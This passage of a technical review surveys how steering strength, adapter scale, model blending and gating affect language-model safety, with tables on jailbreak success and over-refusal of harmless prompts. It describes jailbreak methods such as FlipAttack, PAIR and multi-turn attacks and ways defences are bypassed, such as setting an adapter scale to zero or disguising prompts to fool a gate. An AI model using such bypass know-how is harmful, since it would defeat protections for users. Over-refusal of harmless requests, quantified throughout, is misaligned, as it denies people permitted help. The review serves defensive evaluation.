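In that test, GPT-4o labelled each answer to a jailbreak as either a rejection or a successful jailbreak, with no category for meaningless answers. Sheng and colleagues give an example in which the harmful request was encoded in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits. The model with the refusal vector also replied in Base64, but its reply decodes to nonsense. The vector scored 100% against that type of attack, so GPT-4o apparently counted the nonsense as a rejection.

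Two judges can rate the same answers quite differently. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that detects harmful content, rated all of the unsteered Llama model's answers to one cipher-based attack as safe, while GPT-4o rated none of them as safe. Sheng and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o requiring an explicit refusal and Llama Guard accepting answers that comply in form but contain nothing visibly harmful. A judge like Llama Guard will tend to count broken text as safe, while one that requires a refusal will count some harmless rambling as a failure.

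In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) steered a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. When they applied the steering over a stretch of tokens rather than once, the model could produce degenerate text that still got a favourable safety score.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, where the steering was meant to cause harm, the count of coherent harmful answers was low at strength 5 only because the text had broken down. That count alone could be mistaken for evidence that strong steering is safer than the strength of 3 used in the main experiments.

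To distinguish harmless answers from incoherent ones, an evaluator can report three shares at each steering strength: coherent harmful answers, coherent harmless answers and incoherent answers. A model whose answers are 2% harmful, 96% harmless and 2% incoherent has the same harmful share as one whose answers are 2% harmful, 3% harmless and 95% incoherent, but only the first model is useful.

### AlphaSteer

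Sheng and colleagues' own method, AlphaSteer, tries to leave harmless prompts alone however high the strength goes. It replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation:

h′ = h + λ × Δh

Here Δ is a matrix that should turn the activation of a harmful prompt into the refusal vector r, and the activation of a harmless prompt into almost nothing. Sheng and colleagues build it in three steps:

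1. Collect activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts and find the directions in which these activations have almost no component. They typically keep the 60% of directions where the component is smallest.
2. Build a projection that removes everything outside those directions. Little of a harmless activation survives it.
3. Fit a matrix that turns what survives from 2,000 harmful prompts into r.

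For example, if all harmless activations had the form (a, 0) and all harmful ones the form (a, 2), the matrix could drop the first number and turn the 2 into r. For harmless prompts, λ would then multiply zero, so the harmless question's chance of refusal in the invented table above would stay near 0.01% in every row.

As steering strength increased, the share of attacks blocked rose from 48% to 92% on Llama, from 21% to 97% on Qwen and from 25% to 98% on Gemma. Usefulness stayed nearly flat, with the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered falling by less than 3 points on each model.

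This depends on the harmless prompts in step 1 resembling what users will ask. When step 1 used 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, Llama answered 58% of the XSTest prompts rather than 91%. Leaving out maths problems did little damage. Llama's score on school maths stayed at 84%, and Qwen's fell from 95% to 91%. A deployer in an unusual field would still have to check whether the model refuses harmless requests in that field.

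The strength needed also depends on the attack. The next table shows the share of attacks that AlphaSteer blocked at strengths up to 0.5, the value Sheng and colleagues chose for Llama. AdvPrompter adds natural-sounding text written by another language model, and FlipAttack scrambles the request, for instance by reversing its characters or words.

| Strength | AdvPrompter | FlipAttack, FCS version | FlipAttack, FCW version | FlipAttack, FMM version |
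|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 15% |
| 0.45 | 100% | 49% | 18% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 100% |

Someone who tuned the strength on AdvPrompter alone would settle on 0.1 or 0.2 and have no protection against these versions of FlipAttack. A deployer who lowered the strength from the chosen 0.5 to 0.4 to be cautious would still block every AdvPrompter attack but lose almost all of the protection against FlipAttack. Some of the zero scores for protection may overstate the danger, because a small model may fail to unscramble the request and GPT-4o tends to count anything short of a refusal as a jailbreak.

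### BarrierSteer on four models

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) present BarrierSteer, a method that checks at every token whether to steer. They train small neural networks to score each activation, with negative scores meaning unsafe. The software leaves an activation unchanged if none of its scores are negative. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change that lets the combined score recover at a set rate.

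The strength α sets the rate at which corrections shrink the shortfall. According to the theory, which assumes that activations change smoothly from one token to the next, each correction multiplies the shortfall by e^(−α) or less. It therefore removes at least about 1% of the shortfall at a strength of 0.01, 10% at 0.1 and 63% at 1. This makes α different from λ, which multiplies a vector.

Tran and colleagues tested seven strengths from 0.001 to 1 on four models. Each cell in the table gives the success rate of an adaptive attack, which an attacker optimises against the defended model, followed by over-refusal on XSTest.

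| Strength | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70% / 28% | 74% / 20% | 72% / 42% | 62% / 28% |
| 0.001 | 66% / 33% | 74% / 16% | 18% / 42% | 57% / 28% |
| 0.01 | 73% / 35% | 61% / 15% | 19% / 44% | 25% / 29% |
| 0.1 | 53% / 32% | 20% / 21% | 2% / 43% | 13% / 60% |
| 0.2 | 64% / 34% | 11% / 68% | 2% / 45% | 5% / 67% |
| 1 | 67% / 34% | 7% / 58% | 3% / 49% | 3% / 77% |

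The best strength differs by model. Llama-2 gets most of the protection at 0.001 and nearly all of it at 0.1, with little extra over-refusal. The best balance for Qwen2 is at 0.01, because over-refusal doubles at 0.1. Ministral needs 0.1, but at 0.2 it refuses two-thirds of the harmless prompts and its score on school maths falls from 63% to 10%. Gemma gets little protection against the adaptive attack at any strength. Its result at 0.1 is uncertain even though 53% looks better than the rest, because the standard deviation across runs was 23 points.

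Testing with ordinary jailbreaks would help a deployer much less in choosing a steering strength. On Qwen2, nine standard attack methods succeeded 24% of the time without steering and less than 1% of the time at every strength tested, including 0.001.

Tran and colleagues write that their main results use a strength of 0.01. The main results for Qwen2 match the 0.01 row of the sweep, but those for the other three models match the 0.1 row. Someone who follows the text and uses 0.01 on Ministral would therefore see the adaptive attack succeed 61% of the time, rather than the 20% reported in the main results.

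Results also differ widely between runs, which the averages don't show. At a strength of 0.2, Ministral's maths score averages 10% with a standard deviation of 15 points, so some of the trained networks must have ruined the model's maths while others left much of it intact. A deployer runs only one set of trained networks, so they need the result for that set.

On Qwen2, the maths score fell from 25% to 13% even at the lowest strength. Three other methods that change activations at the same layer gave scores between 12% and 13%, so the set-up may have caused the drop, rather than BarrierSteer's strength. A deployer still can't get both the protection and the original maths ability at any strength in this sweep.

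A strength setting can also have almost no effect. Tran and colleagues tested SaP, an older method that moves an activation back across a learned boundary. When they varied its strength from 1 to 20 on Gemma, the success rate of standard attacks stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%. They conclude that the remaining failures come mainly from the limits of that boundary and of the search for a safe activation, which increasing the strength doesn't fix.

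### Where the best strength falls

The best strengths in these studies range from 0.01 to 2, but the same number means different things in different methods, as it did in the methods that Lowet and Kurzeja compared. A later section covers units that make strengths comparable.

Even within one method, a multiplier that works for one model often doesn't work for another. Sheng and colleagues used 0.5 for Llama and 0.45 for Qwen, but only 0.14 for Gemma. This may be partly because some models have larger activations than others, which changes how large the multiplier needs to be.

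Li and colleagues found that the same steering strength worked best on two models. Their method for reasoning models uses twenty safety principles, such as privacy and child safety. For each principle, they average the activations of safe and unsafe examples separately and take the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one, scaled to length 1. The method adds a principle's direction only if the current activation is closer to the unsafe average, then multiplies the sum of the added directions by the strength, α. At a strength of 2, a prompt that triggers one principle changes the activation by a length of 2, but the change can be much longer if the prompt triggers several.

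In tests of steering strengths up to 2.5, a strength of 2.0 reduced the share of unsafe outputs from 60% to 15% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 80% to 40% on one with 7 billion. Weaker steering had little effect, and part of the gain was lost at 2.5. Both models are versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so the agreement between them is little evidence of how steering would affect other model families.

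The test used to choose 2.0 was probably small, since all four percentages are multiples of five, as they would be with 20 prompts. In the main test, on 2,000 other prompts, unsafe answers from the smaller model fell by only 17%, from 587 to 489, and unsafe reasoning fell by 29%. If the main test used the same configuration, some of the gap between the two tests may come from picking the best of several settings on a few prompts, which favours settings that did well by chance. The difference in prompts may also explain some of the gap.

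The best layer to steer also varies. Li and colleagues got their best results by steering at the last layer. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, middle-to-late layers generally gave the strongest and most stable effect, and Sheng and colleagues steered middle layers. Tuning the strength at one layer does not test it at any other.

There is less evidence on whether the best strength differs between harm categories. Tran and colleagues trained separate networks for each of 14 categories, including cyberattacks and private information. Across all 14, the unsteered model gave harmful answers 22.8% of the time. This fell to 4.7% on average with one category's networks and to 0.9% with all the networks combined. Training on one kind of harm therefore protects against others. But they averaged the results across harms when they compared strengths, so we can't tell whether the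 best strength for one category is also the best for another.

A good result at a single tuned strength shows that the strength works for that model, layer and set of attacks, but not how wide the workable range is. Llama-2 with BarrierSteer tolerates a tenfold change in strength without much extra over-refusal, while Ministral breaks when the strength doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. If only the results at 0.1 were published, the two models would look equally easy to deploy.

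### Steering against over-refusal

Deployers who find a model too cautious can steer it to refuse less. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tests whether this reduces over-refusal without making the model less safe. Goyal and Daumé used five methods to build steering vectors for four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, with 256 training examples. In the version reported here, they also trained each method to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

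On standard checks, the models showed no significant loss in fluency, general knowledge or maths, except with one method on Qwen 7B, and they still refused most plainly worded harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé then put each of 25 jailbreak texts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, making 2,500 attacks. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. PHTest and OR-Bench contain harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

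| Llama 3.1 8B | PHTest prompts answered | OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84% | 43% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference of averages | 92% | 58% | 93% | 27% |
| Linear probe | 94% | 75% | 87% | 25% |
| Supervised vector | 88% | 22% | 98% | 36% |
| ReFT-r1 | 89% | 48% | 94% | 32% |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 93% | 100% | 94% | 30% |

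Safety scores on jailbreaks fell by 19 to 30 points for this model and by 5 to 18 points for the other three. A deployer who ran only the usual tests would have found the model more helpful and about as safe as before.

Comparing odds instead of percentages explains part of this. With the difference of averages, safety on plain requests fell from 97% to 93%, so the odds of a safe answer fell from about 32 to 1 to 13 to 1. Dividing the odds by the same factor on jailbreaks would lower safety from 55% to about 33%, which accounts for most of the drop to the measured 27%. Steering that barely affects requests the model almost always refuses can therefore greatly reduce safety on requests it refuses less reliably.

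That can't be the whole explanation. Partial orthogonalisation makes the steering vector perpendicular to the direction for refusing truly harmful requests. On Qwen 7B, it raised safety by 5 points on plain requests but lowered it by 12 points on jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé looked at the activations and found that a jailbreak text moves a harmful request towards the region where harmless requests lie, so vectors that increase compliance in that region also increase it for the disguised requests.

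The way Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength made the problem harder to notice. They tried strengths of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and, without testing jailbreaks, kept the one with the largest gap between the rates of answering harmless and harmful prompts. They report each method only at the strength they kept, so a deployer can't tell whether half that strength would have given most of the benefit with less damage.

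### Removing the safety cost

Later in the year, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment*, showed that much of the safety lost through steering can be restored afterwards. They worked with vectors for three traits: corrigibility (accepting correction from people), power-seeking and self-awareness. The vectors made jailbreaks more successful, as other studies had found for similar traits.

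Their correction finds one direction b of length 1 and subtracts the part of the steering vector v that lies along it:

v* = v − (b · v) × b

They train b so that the corrected vector should keep words such as "cannot" at least as likely as they are without steering when the model gets harmful requests, some of them inside jailbreak templates. The training enforces two limits while it improves this. On prompts about the trait, the output should stay close to what the original vector gives, and on harmless prompts, refusal words shouldn't become more likely.

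The table gives the average attack success rate at a steering strength of 1 across the three traits and seven attack scenarios, with the worst case in brackets. The third row shows a simpler correction, which removes the refusal direction that researchers normally compute.

| Attack success | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
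| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Usual refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Li and Kasneci also tested steering at six strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, although they had trained the correction only at 0.5 and −0.5, or half those strengths on the larger Qwen. A test at a low strength can easily miss the loss of safety. On Llama, the original vectors raised compliance with plain harmful requests by 0.4 points at a strength of 0.5, by 8 points at 1 and by 24.4 points at 1.5. With the correction, the increase at 1.5 was 2.9 points. Across all the models, attacks and strengths, corrected steering never raised attack success by more than 4.6 points over the unsteered model, even for three kinds of attack that were not used in training.

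The corrected vectors mostly preserved the traits, with on average 105% of the original effect on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. On Qwen2.5-14B, the effect was only about 75% of the original when the steering was positive, which is also where the original vectors had done the most damage. The sweep of steering strengths suggests that this weaker effect does not explain the better safety. With the original vectors at half strength (0.5), one attack, AutoDAN, was still 10.2 points more successful than without steering, compared with 2.5 points for the corrected vectors at full strength.

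False refusals on XSTest were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's. The two limits in the training were essential to this. When Li and Kasneci removed both limits in a test on Llama, attacks became slightly less successful than without steering, but false refusals rose by 50 points.

Li and Kasneci did not correct vectors that reduce over-refusal, which is probably a harder case. Corrigibility and refusal are different behaviours, so a vector can still change corrigibility after its effect on refusal is removed. A vector against over-refusal has to make the model refuse less, and the correction would have to confine that effect to harmless requests. Partial orthogonalisation is meant to do something similar, but it still lowered safety on jailbreaks by 9 to 25 points. Goyal and Daumé built it from plain harmful requests, whereas Li and Kasneci also trained their correction on jailbreaks,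 so theirs might do better. Until someone tests that, a deployer who steers a model to be less cautious needs to test it against jailbreaks at the exact steering strength they plan to use.

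## Adapter scaling and blending with an aligned model

Plain steering adds the same vector to every token's activation. An adapter changes the model's weights, so its effect on activations depends on the text the model is processing. A single number still controls the adapter's strength. A deployer can lower this number when a safety adapter makes the model refuse too much, or raise it for more protection. Some recent systems let the end user or a second, very small network set it.

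### The adapter formula

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large matrices of weights. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves such a matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + a × BA

Here a is the adapter scale. Lowet and Kurzeja attached adapters to eight layers of Qwen3.5-4B. In each of these layers, W holds about 10.5 million numbers, while B and A together hold only 26,624, because B has just four columns and A just four rows.

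At a = 0 the model is the original, and at a = 1 it has the adapter as trained. At 0.5 every weight has moved half as far as it did in training, and at 2 twice as far. Rearranging the formula gives W′ = (1 − a) × W + a × (W + BA), so changing a moves the weights along a straight line from the original weights to the adapted ones, and values above 1 go past the adapted weights. Training normally runs only at a = 1, so the models at scales other than 0 and 1 were not trained directly.

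Software can also merge the adapter into W, which saves computation but fixes the scale for a deployer who receives only the merged weights. A deployer who also has the original weights can recover BA by subtraction and then choose any scale.

### Why half the scale isn't half the effect

The weights change in proportion to a, but the output doesn't. Suppose an input h passes through two layers, and the adapter's changes to them are D₁ and D₂. Ignoring everything else in the model, the output is

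(W₂ + aD₂)(W₁ + aD₁)h = W₂W₁h + a(W₂D₁ + D₂W₁)h + a²D₂D₁h

The last term appears because the second layer's adapter acts on an input that the first layer's adapter has already changed. If all the matrices and h were the number 1, the output would be (1 + a)², which is 1 at scale 0, 2.25 at 0.5, 4 at 1 and 9 at 2. Scale 0.5 would therefore produce 42% of the change that scale 1 does, and scale 2 would produce 267%.

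With eight adapted layers, the output can include terms up to a⁸. Real models also apply non-linear functions between layers and a softmax at the end, so the curve can bend either way. Under greedy decoding, a refusal can appear all at once, at the scale where its first token becomes more likely than the alternative. A test at scale 1 therefore can't show how the model behaves at smaller scales without the kind of certificate a later section describes.

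Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026) measured such a curve in *LARA* for a related kind of adapter, which computes a low-rank correction from the activation at chosen layers and adds it to that activation. They trained the adapter mostly on Python code, using a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then varied the scale. The table shows perplexity on similar code held out from training. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

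| Scale | Adapter at six layers | Adapter at one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 219.37 | 5.51 |

Half the scale gave about 90% of the improvement. Above a scale of 1, the two versions behave differently. At 2, the six-layer adapter is worse than no adapter, while the one-layer adapter still helps. Ekin and colleagues can't fully explain this, but they suspect that the overshoot builds up from layer to layer. That fits the formula above, in which terms involving several layers grow fastest.

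These figures are for code, and refusals may behave differently. Training lowers perplexity at a scale of 1, which would explain why perplexity is lowest near there. Refusals have no comparable reason to peak near 1, so they could become more frequent beyond it. A deployer who doubles the scale of a safety adapter for extra protection could get more refusals, or broken text that a lenient judge counts as safe.

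Lowet and Kurzeja kept their LoRA adapter separate from the model's weights and varied its scale without retraining. Ekin and colleagues present their own scale as a control that LoRA lacks, but that is true only of adapters merged into the weights.

### Decoding-time realignment

Another way to get a model between the original and the safer version is to run both and mix their token scores. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows why this should work for models aligned by a common method.

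The method rewards good responses and penalises the model for drifting too far from its unaligned version. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal aligned model gives each response a probability of

π_aligned(y) ∝ π_unaligned(y) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. A smaller penalty gives stronger alignment. Dividing β by a number λ raises the reward term to the power λ:

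π_λ(y) ∝ π_unaligned(y) × [exp(r(x, y) / β)]^λ

The first formula also shows that the reward term is proportional to π_aligned(y) / π_unaligned(y). Putting that ratio into the second formula removes the reward altogether:

π_λ(y) ∝ π_unaligned(y)^(1 − λ) × π_aligned(y)^λ

So anyone with the two models can work out what a third would do, one trained with a different penalty. Rescaling exactly would mean adding up every possible response, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time. Raising a probability to a power is the same as multiplying its score, which leaves a simple mixture of the two models' scores z:

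softmax(λ × z_aligned + (1 − λ) × z_unaligned)

The blend is the unaligned model at λ = 0 and the aligned model at λ = 1, and above 1 it extrapolates beyond the aligned model. The token-by-token approximation doesn't account for how each model would continue the text. For example, at λ = 0.5 the exact formula lowers the probability of an opening that the two models would continue very differently, and the approximation omits this adjustment.

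How much protection the blend keeps depends on the prompt. The next table uses the two-token model from the section on temperature, in which a response opens with either a refusal or an answer. The aligned model refuses both a plain request and a disguised one 99% of the time. The unaligned model refuses the plain request 20% of the time and the disguised one 0.01% of the time.

| λ (invented data) | Chance of refusing the plain request | Chance of refusing the disguised request |
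|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 96% | 76% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% |

At λ = 1, the model appears equally safe on plain and disguised requests. At λ = 0.5, it still refuses most plain requests but answers nine out of ten disguised ones. A deployer who chose 0.5 after testing only plain requests would badly overestimate the protection.

To test the approximation, Liu and colleagues compared blends with λ from 0.5 to 10 against models trained from scratch with the matching penalty on a summarisation task. The two scored similarly on a judge model's preferences. They also measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the summary that people preferred. On this measure, the gap between the blends and the retrained models widened as λ grew, as they expected for extrapolation.

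For harmful requests, the paper gives an example instead of a success rate. When asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr-7B gave instructions at λ = 0. At λ = 1/6, its response said it didn't condone crime but still gave a general overview. At λ = 1, it strongly advised against the idea, and at λ = 10, the warning started to lose coherence.

Running two models doubles the time and memory needed. Blending their weights instead of their scores avoids this, but the blended models did worse on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality. The rearranged formula shows that scaling an adapter is a way of blending weights, so an adapter scaled to 0.5 may also do worse than an even mixture of scores. None of these studies directly compared the safety of the two methods.

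### Getting the blend from one model

Krishna and colleagues use disentangled safety adapters instead of a second model. The adapters run beside the base model, read its activations and produce their own token scores, which the software mixes with the base model's. Their mixing weight runs the other way, so 1 uses only the base model's scores and 0 uses only the adapter's.

The experiments on Zephyr-7B used several adapter designs. The small adapter is a shrunken network that predicts corrections to the base model's scores. The larger one is a copy of the base model's last two layers, trained for safety. In the targeted versions, the software uses the safety adapter only if a classifier first flags the prompt as unsafe.

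| Version | Weight on base model | Fall in StrongREJECT score | MT-Bench score kept | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA safety training | 0 | 93% | 90% | none, or 100% to blend |
| Small adapter | 0.4 | 45% | 91% | under 1% |
| Copied layers | 0 | 86% | 92% | about 6% |
| Small adapter, targeted | 0 on flagged prompts | 93% | 98% | under 2% |
| Copied layers, targeted | 0 on flagged prompts | 81% | 100% | under 8% |

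The small adapter did best when the base model's scores had a weight of 0.4 in the mixture, and MT-Bench scores dropped quickly at lower weights. This makes sense because the adapter was trained at a weight of 0.5, to correct the base model's scores in an even mixture. At 0, the mixture no longer includes the scores that the adapter was trained to correct.

Targeting mostly hides this problem. The small adapter still runs at 0 on flagged prompts, but MT-Bench contains ordinary questions, so the base model produces most of the graded answers. A user whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets the adapter's poorer text. On JailbreakBench, the targeted small adapter raised the share of safe responses from 15% to 74%, compared with 66% for ordinary LoRA training and 55% for the targeted copied layers.

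### Constitutional adapters

Lowet and Kurzeja build each of their adapters from two others. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice transcripts based on Anthropic's principles, and a similar number based on a handbook about careful work that contains no ethics. They trained one adapter on each set, starting from the same initial values, and subtracted the second (the control) from the first:

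W′ = W + a × (B_C A_C − B_K A_K)

Here C stands for the constitution and K for the control. Both adapters pick up the style and format of machine-written documents, and the subtraction is meant to cancel what they share. The result is also a low-rank adapter, with rank eight instead of four. Both original adapters were trained on the base Qwen model, before its chat training, and their difference was attached to the chat model without further training.

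Subtracting the control adapter from the constitution adapter made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks. PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps refining a jailbreak, succeeded 44% of the time against the undefended model. With the control adapter alone, it succeeded at least 97% of the time, even though that adapter's training documents were harmless. The constitution adapter alone cut PAIR's success rate by 17 to 31 points, and subtracting the control increased the cut to between 40 and 44 points. Against multi-turn attacks, the subtraction roughly doubled the gain, from 15 points to 30.

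Lowet and Kurzeja ran the control adapter at a scale of −1 to test one possible explanation, that the adapter had learned to comply with anything and subtracting it simply added refusals. The adapter weakened the defence and increased compliance at −1, much as it did at 1, which counts against this explanation. The effect is also clearly non-linear, because if behaviour changed in proportion to the scale, reversing the sign would have strengthened the defence.

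They treat 1 as the natural scale for the subtracted adapter, since each half of it was trained at 1. A refusal vector computed from average activations has no such reference point. They settled on 0.3 for it, which gave the best defence with an acceptable increase of about 10 points in refusals on XSTest. The adapter's natural scale is still partly a convention, because neither training run used the subtracted adapter, so nothing in training made 1 the best value for it.

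The sweep tested every adapter scale on four fixed jailbreaks, two multi-turn attacks and the two sets of harmless prompts. On multi-turn attacks, the adapter did better than refusal steering and better than two system-prompt safety instructions, which have no strength setting.

Over-refusal rises by an average of 10 to 18 points across refusal steering and the adapters, but at a scale of 1 the increase varies widely between training runs of the same adapter. The table shows the change from the undefended model, in percentage points, for three runs with different random seeds, all at a scale of 1.

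| Change at scale 1 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo attacks that failed | +15.8 | +21.6 | +34.3 |
| ActorAttack attacks that failed | +32.4 | +28.5 | +47.8 |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | +16.2 | +7.1 | +34.6 |
| Refusals of harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts | +6.6 | +5.0 | +12.8 |
| Coding tasks passed | −21.8 | −18.6 | −21.9 |
| Tool calls correct | −17.5 | −7.7 | −17.6 |

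The third adapter seems to have the same effects as the other two, only stronger. It blocks the most attacks and adds two to five times as many XSTest refusals as the others. Scaling it down might make it behave like them, but a deployer would have to test that adapter at a range of scales to find out, because the average of the three doesn't describe any of them. Seed 2 offers the best trade-off, with nearly the same multi-turn defence as seed 1 and much smaller side effects.

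Adapters also hold up better than system prompts in long conversations. Lowet and Kurzeja put up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and a jailbreak. As the padding grew, the safety instructions lost their effect and eventually did worse than no instructions. The adapters, which act on every token, kept working.

The evidence is limited to models with at most 8 billion parameters, and effects in the three other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable. Lowet and Kurzeja also didn't test white-box attacks, in which the attacker uses the weights to optimise a prompt against the adapter. They intend the adapter for models behind an API, where the provider controls the scale and could raise it for a user who keeps trying jailbreaks. Resistance to white-box attacks would matter little for an open model, since anyone who downloads it can set the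 scale to 0.

### Scales that users choose

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, propose handing the choice to the user. They train one copy of a model to prefer harmless answers and another to prefer harmful ones, by swapping the labels in the same data, and subtract the second copy's weights from the first. They do the same for helpfulness. The user then sets a coefficient η for each:

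θ = θ_base + η_helpful × φ_helpful + η_harmless × φ_harmless

where θ stands for all the model's weights and φ for the two differences. On Llama 3.1 8B they tried five values of each coefficient, from −1 to 1. Scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which came from two trained scoring models, moved smoothly in the expected directions.

Both coefficients default to 1 because scores on a validation set peaked near there. A coefficient of 1 doesn't mean the same thing here as for an ordinary adapter, because the difference includes both the harmless copy's change and the reverse of the harmful copy's change. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two copies' changes pointed in roughly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.68). If the changes were equally large, a coefficient of 1 moves the model about 1.7 times as far towards harmlessness as the harmless training alone did.

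Using only the positive halves gave a harmlessness score of 1.27, while using the full differences gave 3.25. Liang and colleagues conclude that the negative halves contribute something distinct. They may, but both versions used a coefficient of 1, so some of the gain could come just from the full differences making a larger change.

The effect of a given coefficient also depends on the training method. At the default, the model refused 10.1% of ordinary factual questions, about half the rate of two models trained by reinforcement learning. When Liang and colleagues built the vectors with a reinforcement-learning method and otherwise kept the procedure the same, refusals on the same model rose to 69.8%. A user moving a slider marked "harmlessness" from 0 to 1 would not know which refusal rate to expect.

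Users could also move the slider below zero, and at −1 the harmlessness vector pushes the model towards harmful answers. Liang and colleagues suggest that negative values are useful for neutral preferences such as verbosity, which seems right, but a deployer who offers a harmlessness setting would need to enforce a minimum value and test the model at that value. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose good coefficients remains an open problem.

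### Scales that a gate chooses

The remaining option is to choose the scale automatically for each prompt. *CLEAR* (2026) adds a gate, a small network with 664,129 parameters in the version whose size is reported, which reads the prompt's activations at three layers and produces a number g(x) between 0 and 1. That number becomes the adapter scale:

W′ = W + g(x) × BA

The software first runs the prompt with the adapter off to compute the gate value g(x), then uses that value for the whole answer. The gate is trained to score unsafe prompts higher than safe ones, with extra weight on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that resemble them. The adapter is trained only on unsafe prompts paired with safe responses.

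The table compares the gated adapter with the original models and with a separately trained adapter that is always on. The attacks come from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model and method | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | School maths solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% |
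| Llama 3 8B, gated | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, always on | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, gated | 0.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% |

On Llama, the gate recovers most of the lost maths ability with almost no drop in safety. On Gemma, it recovers less than half, and the model refuses twice as many harmless prompts as it does with the always-on adapter. The always-on adapter isn't CLEAR's own, so the table doesn't show how CLEAR's adapter would perform with g fixed at 1.

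Gates seem to work better in larger models. In a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 78% of the time. With 7 billion parameters, this rose to 96%. Even then, unsafe prompts scored only 0.24 higher on average than safe ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate must therefore be assigning many prompts intermediate scales, where the adapter's effect is hardest to predict.

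In the targeted version of Krishna and colleagues' system, a classifier scores each prompt, and the safety adapter switches on only when the score reaches a threshold the deployer has to choose. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also sends more harmless prompts to the adapter, which is the same trade-off as in choosing a scale. The deployer still has to set the blending weight for flagged prompts, so there are now two settings to choose.

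CLEAR has no threshold when it generates text. (A threshold of 0.5 appears only in a separate analysis of the gate's accuracy.) The choice moves into the training of the gate, where the developers decide how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake and how far apart the scores should be. The deployer can still override the result. Multiplying g(x) by a constant c gives

W′ = W + c × g(x) × BA

and the published figures hold at c = 1. Someone who finds the model too cautious can set c to 0.5, and someone with the weights can set it to 0.

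A gate changes where failures come from. In an invented example, attacks succeed 1% of the time with the adapter on and 40% with it off. If a simple on-off gate catches 95% of attacks, the overall success rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 3%, and two-thirds of the successes come from the few prompts that the gate missed. If attackers find a disguise that the gate misses half the time, the rate rises to 20.5%, even though the adapter has not changed. *CLEAR* acknowledges that unsafe prompts with low scores can bypass the adapter.

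An evaluation of a gated adapter therefore has to include attacks designed to lower the gate's score, at the threshold or multiplier the deployer will use. *CLEAR* includes an exploratory test in which an attacker alters Gemma's activations directly. The attack succeeded up to 18.4% of the time with the gated defence and up to 54% with the always-on adapter. But few real attackers can change a model's activations, while most can write a long conversation that works up to a harmful request. The HarmBench and XSTest results don't show how the gate would score such a conversation, and constitutional adapters had their largest advantage over refusal steering on these multi-turn attacks.

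## Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort changes how much text a model writes before it answers, without changing the model's weights as adapter scaling does. With named levels such as low and high, the model still determines how long it thinks about each prompt. Some services instead offer a token budget, an upper limit that the model may never reach. Thinking costs money and takes time, so a deployer might choose low effort for a customer service bot and high effort for a coding agent.

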